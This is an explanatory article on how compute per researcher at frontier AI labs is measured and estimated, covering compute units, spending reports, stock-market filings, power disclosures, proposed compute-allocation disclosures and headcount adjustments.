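# Compute per researcher at frontier AI labs

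## What compute per researcher measures

Compute per researcher is the computing power an AI lab devotes to research, divided by the number of people doing that research. Economists and forecasters use the ratio to study what drives progress at the frontier labs, the handful of companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI among them) that train the most capable AI models. Labs also use it to recruit. According to AI News, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called having "basically the most compute per researcher" a strategic advantage, partly because it attracts the best people. No lab publishes the figure. Outsiders estimate it from spending reports, stock-market filings, chip counts and headcounts, and their estimates depend heavily on which compute and which people they count, and on the unit they use.

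### Compute and its units

Compute is the calculation that chips carry out. It is easiest to measure in chip-hours; a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, building the largest model occupied 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for about 56 days. That is roughly 1.4 million chip-hours, or $2.75 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

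A more direct measure is the number of arithmetic steps the chips perform, which engineers call floating-point operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress, puts GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, somewhere between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. To turn operations into chip-hours one needs the chip's top speed and the utilization, the share of that speed a run really achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that goes all the way to money:

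cost = operations ÷ (top speed per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10²⁵ operations on H100s, whose top speed is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, needs about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilization. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $22 million. Denain and Wu allow for 15% to 35% utilization in ordinary training, which changes the cost from $37 million at the low end of utilization to $16 million at the high end.

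Chip-hours on different kinds of chip are not directly comparable. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) found that 8.34 million hours on H100s and 4.9 million on an older AMD chip went into Olmo 3, and reported the two figures separately for this reason. The usual remedy is to convert chips to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses this unit to compare labs with very different mixes of hardware. The conversion is only approximate. The H800, a variant Nvidia made for the Chinese market, matches the H100's top speed but moves data more slowly, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can do different amounts of work in practice.

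### What a lab does with its compute

Some of a lab's compute serves users, for example by generating ChatGPT's replies. The amount depends on how many users there are and how much they ask. The rest is research compute, which includes both experiments and training. Many sources call it R&D compute.

The best-known part of research compute is the final training run, which produces a model the lab releases. The rest is experiment compute, which covers tests at various scales, synthetic data, failed runs, models that never ship, and the "derisking" runs a lab uses to rehearse a big run before starting it. Experiment compute is usually the larger part. Of the 8.34 million H100-hours behind Olmo 3, 6.85 million (82%) went to development and 1.49 million to final runs. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) analyzed the logs of Moshi, a speech model, and found that design and tuning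 took 71% of the compute and the final models less than 4%. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024.

At these shares, including the final runs makes little difference to the level of the ratio, but it can matter more for growth. The team that reported the Olmo 3 figures had put development at only about half of total compute for its earlier models, which went through fewer stages of training. A move from 50% to 82% would by itself make experiment compute grow 1.6 times as much as research compute over the same period. Olmo is a small project compared with a frontier lab, so frontier labs may not have seen a shift of the same size.

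Two things blur the line between research and serving customers. First, research involves a lot of inference, which means running a finished or half-finished model to get output from it. In the last stage of training the larger Olmo reasoning model, 87% of the energy went into having the model write practice answers. This is computationally the same as serving customers, and it counts as research compute because of its purpose. Second, AI systems that help researchers write code also run on inference compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat this compute as a separate input alongside people and experiment compute, but they found no data on how much labs spend on it.

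Idle time is the other complication. Denain and Wu point out that chips are less busy during experiments than during final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. A dollar of experiment compute therefore buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training, so a ratio in dollars or chip-hours overstates how much computation each researcher gets.

### From idea to result

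Most research at a lab follows a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers to describe this loop. A researcher might suspect, for example, that a new version of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate the words of a text to each other, would give the same quality with less compute. Coming up with the idea and planning the test takes less time than implementing it. She has to write the new version into an existing codebase, then find out why it crashes or gives wrong numbers. One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month implementing variants of this kind.

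Researchers need chips once they have code to run. The first tests are small, and most of the time goes into writing them. Later tests are larger, and the researcher mainly waits for them to run, since the small runs have already exposed most of the bugs. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews by the research nonprofit Forethought with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, describes this pattern. One of the five said that a backlog of jobs was already waiting for compute. Somebody still has to watch the runs, stop the hopeless ones early and interpret the output. If the idea survives, it goes to the people who plan the next big training run. Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, said in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that experiments at that stage are meant to reduce uncertainty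 before the lab commits the compute.

Both sets of interviews date from 2024, and the human part of the work has changed a great deal since. By 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to figures cited in the same interview. Coding was the slow part of small experiments. If it now takes a fraction of the time, researchers can presumably send far more jobs to the same chips, and waiting for compute takes up a larger share of the total time.

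### Three forms of the ratio

A figure for compute per researcher means little without a unit, a definition of staff and a period. For example, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) charts "research compute per employee" for four labs. Research compute here excludes training runs, so it corresponds to experiment compute. The employee count includes operations and product staff because the headcount data do not separate them out.

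The choice of unit matters most, and three are in common use. Dollars per researcher is the easiest to get, since companies report spending in dollars, and it can be compared directly with salaries when a manager is deciding whether to spend the next million on chips or people. But the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so a lab that holds its spending per researcher constant still gives each researcher about 50% more compute every year.

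Measuring compute per researcher in physical units, such as H100-equivalents or operations, removes the price effect. But it treats an H100-hour as equally useful to a researcher in 2022 and 2026, which is questionable now that models are much larger.

Hence near-frontier experiments per researcher. A near-frontier experiment is a test run at or close to the scale of the largest current training run, and labs need some of them because small tests can mislead. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training models on human ratings of their answers, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2. Whitfill and Wu estimate the number a lab can afford as

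near-frontier experiments = x × (experiment compute ÷ training compute)

where x is the gain from extrapolation. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, x is 1,000; if only a full-scale test will do, x is 1. Software progress, meaning improvements in algorithms and methods that give more capability from the same compute, leaves this count where it was, because it makes the experiment and the frontier run better in the same proportion. It does raise the number of experiments a lab can run at a fixed level of capability. Algorithms that are twice as efficient allow twice as many.

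How much weight to give the number of near-frontier experiments is open to dispute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) observes that the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. It argues that if these experiments were the limit, algorithms would have improved more and more slowly. This is a fair point about the world as a whole but a weaker one about a single lab, which may have kept its own count steady by spending more. There is also no agreed cut-off for what counts as near-frontier. Forethought gives 1% of a lab's compute as an example, but by that definition a lab of any size can run a hundred experiments at once, so the count per researcher falls whenever the lab hires.

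### How the ratio grows

The growth factor of compute per researcher is the growth factor of compute divided by that of staff. If compute quadruples and staff doubles, the ratio doubles. Dividing percentage increases gives the wrong answer, because these increases are 300% for compute, 100% for staff and 100% for the ratio. For the near-frontier form, the result is also divided by the growth factor of the largest training run.

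A hypothetical example shows how far the three forms can diverge in a single year. A lab's experiment compute and largest training run each grow fourfold, its staff doubles, and the price of compute falls in line with the 49% trend.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute (H100-equivalent hours) | 400 million | 1,600 million | ×4 |
| Researchers | 1,000 | 2,000 | ×2 |
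| Largest training run (H100-equivalent hours) | 40 million | 160 million | ×4 |
| Price per H100-equivalent hour | $2.00 | $1.34 | ÷1.49 |
| **Dollars per researcher** | $800,000 | $1.07 million | ×1.34 |
| **H100-equivalent hours per researcher** | 400,000 | 800,000 | ×2 |
| **Full-scale experiments per researcher** | 1 per 100 | 1 per 200 | ×0.5 |

Between the first year and the second, compute per researcher rises from the equivalent of 46 H100s running all year to 91, but each researcher's chance of testing an idea at full scale halves. The lab has enough compute for ten full-scale experiments in each year, and twice as many people share them in the second.

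The invented lab is not an extreme case. Epoch AI finds that the compute used for the largest language-model training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A lab that followed that trend and doubled its staff each year would need to expand its experiment compute tenfold a year to keep the near-frontier ratio constant. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's entire fleet grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

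### Why the ratio matters

People are interested in compute per researcher mostly because they want to know whether more researchers or more chips would speed up AI progress. The binding input is the one that would help a lab most if it had more, because the lab has comparatively plenty of the other. If compute is binding, a new hire's experiments wait in a queue. Her ideas may be better than those of the people ahead of her, which helps somewhat, but the lab runs no more experiments than before. If research labor is binding, chips sit idle or run second-rate experiments because there aren't enough people to think of better ones, so each extra researcher adds a lot.

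The same reasoning applies to AI systems that do research, so research labor can mean human effort alone or human effort plus the equivalent effort of AI. Forethought asked its five interviewees to imagine that every employee at their company had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labor. They guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the running time of experiments as the main obstacle. Five people's guesses about a hypothetical are thin evidence, but they illustrate how much a compute limit could reduce the gains from extra labor. The interviewees expected that extra labor would still help through better-designed experiments, fewer subtle bugs and earlier decisions to stop experiments.

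Compute per researcher alone does not show whether compute or labor limits a lab's research. A lab may have a lot of compute per researcher because chips are cheap relative to salaries, or because its experiments have grown so large that researchers with less compute could do nothing useful. The answer also depends on how compute is measured. When Whitfill and Wu fitted a formula linking labor and compute to data from four labs, physical compute and researchers appeared to be good substitutes, but near-frontier experiments and researchers each appeared to be of little use without the other.

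## Estimating a lab's research compute

Whitfill and Wu needed a figure for each lab's research compute to fit their formula. Outsiders can estimate this from reports of what a lab spends, from stock-market filings, from the chips and electricity the lab uses, or by scaling up from the size of the models it releases.

### Reported spending

The Information and The New York Times saw financial documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. They reported that its compute spending for 2024 included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research, amortized over "multiple years". Amortizing spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so the $1 billion is only part of what OpenAI spent on research compute that year. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and doubled the $1 billion to $2 billion. That brings the total to $6.8 billion, of which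 $5 billion (74%) was research compute, including training, and the rest went on serving users.

The two-year spread is a guess. If OpenAI used three years, research compute comes to $6 billion. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI checked the total against revenue. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024 and lost a lot of money, so it must have spent well over $4 billion, and spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a believable margin of about 50%. This supports the total but doesn't test how OpenAI divided its spending between research and training.

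The reported figures put research and training compute at 1:3, but "training" in OpenAI's accounts covers more than the final training runs of released models, which Epoch AI finds took only about a tenth of all research compute. Epoch AI priced the final runs of the models OpenAI released or announced between roughly March 2024 and March 2025 at about $500 million, a sixth of the $3 billion training figure. Even the high estimate for the most expensive model, GPT-4.5, is $1.2 billion, based on 100,000 H100s running for 165 days at $3 per GPU-hour. OpenAI has not explained how it separates training from research, but the rest of the $3 billion presumably paid for experiment compute. The 1:3 ratio also compares only part of the research cost with a full year of training. With Epoch AI's correction, it is 2:3. For compute per researcher, it is safest to add the two amounts together and ignore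 OpenAI's labels.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's research compute in 2025 at about $8 billion, half of its $16.3 billion cloud bill. OpenAI's total research and development expense that year was $19 billion, so research compute made up a little over 40% of it. Cloud bills are a good guide for OpenAI because it rents nearly all its chips, but they are of little use for Google or Meta, which mostly own theirs.

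### From dollars to chip-hours to operations

OpenAI's $5 billion for 2024 can serve as an example. Denain and Wu's formula, run backwards, turns it into operations in two steps.

At $2 per H100-hour, $5 billion buys 2.5 billion H100-hours, or 285,000 H100s running all year. Epoch AI considers $1.50 to $3 a reasonable price range for the period, which gives 3.3 billion hours at the low price and 1.7 billion at the high one.

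An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that most training uses, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At full utilization, 2.5 billion H100-hours would yield 8.9 × 10²⁷ operations. At 25% utilization they yield 2.2 × 10²⁷, enough for 22 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

The utilization figure is the weakest part of this estimate. A quarter is a fair guess for a long training run, but research is less efficient. Utilization is also lower in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises on tasks and receives rewards for good answers, because much of that work is inference. Denain and Wu put it at 5% to 20% in the body of their article but 1% to 10% in the appendix. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how its research compute divides among these kinds of work. At 10% utilization and $3 per chip-hour, the $5 billion bought about 6 × 10²⁶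 operations, and at 35% and $1.50 it bought about 4 × 10²⁷. Because these results differ by a factor of seven, it makes sense to stop at chip-hours unless a question requires operations.

### Stock-market filings

Public companies have to publish accounts, so their filings are firmer evidence than leaks. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their spending on research compute. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025.

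Denain and Wu used these filings to check whether other companies also spent a small share of their research compute on final training runs, as OpenAI did. They listed the models each company released in a window one quarter later than the spending, since a lab pays for a model some months before releasing it. They converted each model's training operations to dollars and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different draws for price, utilization and any missing operation counts. Final runs came to 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

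The MiniMax figure depends heavily on the cost of Hailuo 02, its video generator. The company disclosed too little about the model for a good estimate, and Denain and Wu put its cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, which is too low because the $141 million still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing them. Z.ai's total covers fees to outside suppliers but leaves out its own servers, so its true share is probably a bit below 12.3%. Denain and Wu had expected both companies to devote a larger share of their compute to final runs than OpenAI, since a lab behind the frontier can copy what works and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but it is hard to conclude more from three companies with wide errors.

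Anthropic is a much larger case. It filed a Form S-1, the registration document for a US share offering, on October 26, 2026, and an amended version a week later. It reports its compute costs under "compute and infrastructure". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the half-year totals. Sacra's investor-research page *Anthropic* gives the third quarter of 2026 and the nine-month totals, from which the third quarter of 2025 can be found by subtraction. Sacra also reports that revenue in the second quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion, was 2.08 times the compute expense, which is enough to divide the first half of 2026 into quarters.

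| Period | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.33 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.05 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.4 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.86 billion |

For comparison, the whole of 2023 cost $433 million, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

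The filing can also be used to check leaked figures. The Information had reported that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic spent $4.38 billion in the first nine months, which leaves $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter. That is between the $2.05 billion it spent in the third quarter and the $3.4 billion it spent in the first quarter of 2026. The leak was about right, which is some reason to trust the similar reports about OpenAI.

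These totals include the compute used to serve customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and that an estimated less than a third went to serving customers. If everything except serving counts as research, Anthropic's research compute cost at least $5.9 billion in those six months, more than OpenAI's in all of 2024. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is preliminary and "may be changed".

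Price is a bigger problem here than the split. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about $5 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term compute, for which Anthropic paid a higher price than under its long-term contracts. If the premium was 50%, dividing the whole bill by the long-term price overstates Anthropic's chip-hours by 20%. If Anthropic paid double, the overstatement is about a third. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, a data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second data center. If the $15 billion covered only Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent-hour, so the real price is lower. The same article says chip-hour prices in general rose about 30% in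 the first months of 2026. A flat $2 an hour was a reasonable assumption for 2025 but is not reasonable for 2026.

Google's accounts are less helpful because its parent company, Alphabet, does not report Google DeepMind separately. The closest item is "Alphabet-level activities", which cost $16.76 billion in 2025 and consisted mainly of shared AI research, along with some philanthropy, legal costs and personnel costs. If compute made up the same share of this as it did of OpenAI's research expense, Google DeepMind spent about $7 billion on compute. Google makes many of its own chips and pays no cloud provider's profit margin, so Epoch AI thinks an H100-equivalent hour costs it less than $1. At that price, $7 billion would keep more than 800,000 H100-equivalents running all year. Epoch AI's own estimate from the accounts is on the order of a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

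### Chips and electrical power

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its computing capacity over time, measured in electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting these figures into chip counts takes three steps.

The first step is to decide whether the gigawatts refer to the power drawn by the computing equipment or by the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI assigns a 90% probability to the first reading and 10% to the second. If the second is correct, the computing equipment's power would be lower than the stated figure by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

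Next, Epoch AI divides the power OpenAI added each year among types of chip, in proportion to Nvidia's sales of each type. It assumes a chip starts running half a quarter to two quarters after Nvidia records the sale. The mix affects the estimate because newer chips provide more computing power per watt. Including its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, draws about 2,090 watts and has 2.53 times the computing power of an H100. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s and about 1,210 if they are GB200s.

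The last step is to add up the chips. Working from power, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. As a check, it also estimated the total from OpenAI's cloud bill and rental prices and got 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the two estimates are further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

This gap affects the worked conversion above. If OpenAI's fleet grew smoothly from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 during 2024, it averaged about 214,000, which gives 1.9 billion H100-equivalent hours for all the company's work, including inference. But $6.8 billion at $2 an hour would buy 3.4 billion hours, so OpenAI would have to have paid about $3.60 an hour for the two figures to match. Part of the higher price is plausible, because one-year H100 rentals cost about $3 an hour in 2023,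 making older contracts more expensive, and part of the fleet consisted of an earlier chip, the A100. The bill may also have covered more than chip time. Based on the power figures, OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was about 1.4 billion H100-equivalent hours rather than 2.5 billion.

The same calculation for 2025 gives an average fleet of about 900,000 chips and a price of $2.07 per chip-hour, which matches the usual assumption. OpenAI's research compute grew 1.6-fold from 2024 to 2025 when measured in dollars and almost threefold when measured in chip-hours based on power, so the choice of method changes the growth rate as well as the level.

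An estimate can also be off by a factor of two if it mixes arithmetic precisions or dates. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by the chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is twice the 16-bit speed used in the worked conversion. OpenAI was using half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 900,000, for research at the end of 2025, but the average over the year was nearer 450,000. Dividing the year-end research fleet by the average number of staff during the year would roughly double the ratio.

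For the other four labs the evidence is thinner. These are Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, which include inference:

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power disclosures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, times an assumed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power |
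| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, times an assumed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its known data centers |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its chips sit in two well-studied data centers in Memphis. The Anthropic figure starts from OpenAI's estimate, given to its investors, that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI did for Nvidia's. A single Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic has the equivalent of 470,000 H100s, so a total above a million is plausible.

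Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's compute by multiplying the 4.98 million H100-equivalents Google owns by 69%, the share already in operation, and then by 46%, DeepMind's share of the compute in operation. The 46% is mostly judgment. Google has disclosed that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, but the cloud business also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for companies, and the other half serves advertising and search as well as DeepMind. Meta also uses its chips for recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, and Epoch AI calls its estimate of how Meta splits its chips "pretty rough".

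Estimating a lab's research compute requires both its total compute and the share used for research. According to reported figures, research used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and most of Anthropic's. There are no comparable figures for the other three labs.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips and sells access to them, and OpenAI's figures probably exclude this compute. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. The amount of research compute would stay the same, since OpenAI cannot move Microsoft's chips over to research, but with a 25% increase, research's share of the total would fall from 50% to 40%. Applying the 50% to the larger total would then overstate research compute by a quarter. Anthropic pays for the compute its partners use to serve Claude, so its totals already include it. Epoch AI estimates that this partner compute was roughly a tenth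 of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

### Scaling up from a published model

When a lab has disclosed neither its spending nor its power, its models may be the only basis for an estimate. The estimate converts the operations of the lab's final training runs to chip-hours, then multiplies by the ratio of research compute to final-run compute. Based on Denain and Wu's shares, that ratio is about 10 for OpenAI, 8 for Z.ai and 4 for MiniMax.

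A final run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $225 million at 25% utilization and $2 an hour. Research compute would then cost between $1 billion and $2.3 billion. This range is already wide, and error in the utilization figure would widen it. The ratios apply to all of a lab's final runs over a period. OpenAI's final runs include GPT-4o, the video model Sora and several smaller releases as well as GPT-4.5, so scaling up from a lab's best-known model alone underestimates its research compute.

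For most frontier models, the starting number is an outsider's guess. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders probably overestimate partly because they infer compute from how capable a model is. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, and if he is right, such inferences will tend to be too high.

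If outsiders estimate a Claude run at twice its real size, they also double their estimate of Anthropic's research compute, because the method multiplies the size of the run by 10. Anthropic's filing makes it possible to work backward from the total. Anthropic spent roughly $6 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026, and a tenth of that, $600 million, would pay for two or three runs of 10²⁶ operations. If Anthropic did fewer or smaller runs than that, final runs were less than a tenth of its research compute, and the multiplier of 10 is too small for it. Kaplan's correction therefore lowers the estimate of Anthropic's training runs but not of its research compute, which is fixed by the filing, so more of the total is left for experiments.

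Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies could publish each model's training compute right away, since they already know it. The calculation would then no longer start from a guess, though the multiplier would remain uncertain.

### What labs disclose, and what they could

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) presents three measurements, one of which is how the company allocates compute. During the week of July 13 to 20, AI-driven research and development took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic cautioned that the 6% does not measure the effort it puts into safety, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training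 frontier models, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). This would mean that a safety researcher typically uses fewer chips than a colleague working on capabilities.

Anthropic did not give the total that both percentages are shares of, but the filing allows a rough estimate. The third-quarter bill averages about $750 million a week. If two thirds of it still went to research, the weekly research budget was about $500 million, with $60 million for AI-driven work and $30 million for safety. Spending was rising fast, so the figures for a week in mid-July were probably lower than these quarterly averages. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to check such numbers.

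Researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, want labs to disclose much more. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland is interested in slowing AI development, and he argues that almost any limit on AI research is easy to evade if a company has compute that nobody monitors.

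*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a lab could measure and report its compute use. The lab would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, chip type, time, and the person or agent responsible. It would convert chip-hours on different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs into categories using a mixture of AI and human judgment, and estimate how much of its compute stood idle. Then, perhaps every two weeks, it would publish the breakdown with its conversion ratios and an estimated error rate. Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic scheme, for example by using outside compute or mislabeling its research. They believe extra auditing could keep the error around 6% even then.

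One made-up example of a disclosure gives 64% of compute to capabilities research, 4% to other research, 19% to serving customers, 2% to customer traffic that later becomes training data, 4% to checking for misuse and 7% to idle chips. The first two add up to 68% for research. The idle 7% also belongs partly to research, but estimates based on power or chip counts treat every installed chip as if it were working.

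The log would be more useful than the published summary for calculating compute per researcher, because it separates inference by the company's own staff and agents from other research jobs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues could not find a figure for this inference, and the example disclosure does not list it separately.

The categories would also need careful definition. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, so that companies cannot avoid a limit by relabeling. Doubtful cases between safety and capabilities research don't affect the ratio, because both are research. But counting doubtful cases between research and product development as capabilities work would make research compute look larger than it is. Percentages also don't give the amount of compute, so unless labs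 published their total chip-hours as well, outsiders would still have to estimate the total from filings or power use.

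## Choosing and counting the researchers

Calculating compute per researcher also requires counting people. Headcounts are easier to find than compute figures, but they usually cover all of a lab's employees, many of whom never run an experiment.

### Four possible denominators

The count of all employees is the only one that labs and reporters regularly publish. It includes sales, legal, finance and support staff.

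Technical staff means researchers and engineers. The two are hard to tell apart because OpenAI and Anthropic both use the title "member of technical staff" for either. The term also covers engineers who work with customers and do no AI research, such as one who helps a bank install Claude. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the open roles on the labs' hiring pages in early March 2026. Jobs helping customers adopt AI, such as "forward deployed engineer", made up 11% of Anthropic's openings and 17% of OpenAI's.

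The number of research staff is the best denominator for research compute. It should include the engineers who build and run experiments, because experiments depend on their work as much as on the ideas. No frontier lab publishes this number.

The narrowest definition counts people with a compute allocation, meaning those who can submit experiments to the lab's chips. It suits questions about queues, since these are the people who wait in them. The job log that Dean and Larsen propose would supply the count. The count should cover only people who run experiments or training, because Anthropic's sales and legal staff now run AI agents, which also use chips.

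Labs also differ in which work they do themselves. Google's sales organization sells DeepMind's Gemini models, so Google DeepMind needs few salespeople. SpaceXAI was advertising 27 jobs in human data work, such as labeling, which other labs mostly contract out. OpenAI had 21 openings for chip designers, and Anthropic had none. If two labs had equal compute and equally large research teams, the one that sold its own models would have less compute per employee.

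### Dated headcounts

Anthropic has the best headcount figures because they come from its S-1. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the filing lists roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026.

We can estimate a point between them. Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language report *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's study of its own workforce, says the company tripled in size over the previous year. That implies about 1,800 people in September 2025. The revenue figures are consistent with this: Anthropic took in about $2.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and its revenue per employee for the 12 months to that September was $1.4 million, which requires at least 1,800 employees.

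OpenAI's headcounts come from press reports. The Information's staff chart listed "more than 3,000" employees when Palazzolo and Muppidi (2025) updated it in November 2025. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported about 4,500 in March 2026 and said OpenAI wanted to reach about 8,000. The staff chart still listed roughly 4,500 in July (Palazzolo, 2026). Either hiring had stalled or nobody had updated the chart's headcount, so the July figure may be out of date.

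For earlier years there is Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, an undated newsletter evidently from late 2023.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 770 |
| End of 2024 | 940 | – |
| September 2025 | about 1,800 (inferred) | – |
| November 2025 | – | more than 3,000 |
| March 2026 | – | about 4,500 |
| September 2026 | 5,300 | – |

The evidence for Google DeepMind and for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, is much poorer. Alphabet's accounts don't help with Google DeepMind's staff or its compute, and DeepSeek is a private company. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts for both labs from PitchBook, a commercial database of private companies, which has a new figure for each lab about once a year. Their data end in 2024, so they can't be used to calculate a current ratio for either lab. Google also merged DeepMind with another of its research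 groups, Google Brain, in 2023, so headcounts from before and after the merger describe different organizations.

### Year-end counts

A fast-growing lab has far more people at the end of a year than its average for that year. For example, someone who joined Anthropic in September 2026 used none of the compute the company bought in January.

If Anthropic's staff tripled smoothly over the 12 months to September 2026, it averaged about 3,200 people. The closing count of 5,300 is 65% higher. Dividing a year's compute by the closing count would therefore understate compute per employee by almost 40%. For a lab whose staff grows smoothly by a factor *g* in a year, the overstatement is

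closing headcount ÷ average headcount = *g* × ln *g* ÷ (*g* − 1)

This comes to 1.39 for a lab that doubles and 1.65 for one that triples.

Press coverage of the S-1 often makes the mistake of dividing a period's total by the headcount at its end. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives an average staff cost of $106,920 per employee per month for the third quarter of 2026, which is $1.7 billion divided by three months and by the 5,300 people employed on the quarter's last day. Using the quarter's average of about 4,600 people gives $122,000. The gap is wider over a full year. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) compares Anthropic's revenue per employee, $6.6 million, with Nvidia's, $7.2 million, dividing 12 months of revenue by the latest headcount in both cases. With average headcount, Anthropic's figure would be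 nearly $11 million. That is probably higher than Nvidia's, which would change less because its workforce grows much more slowly.

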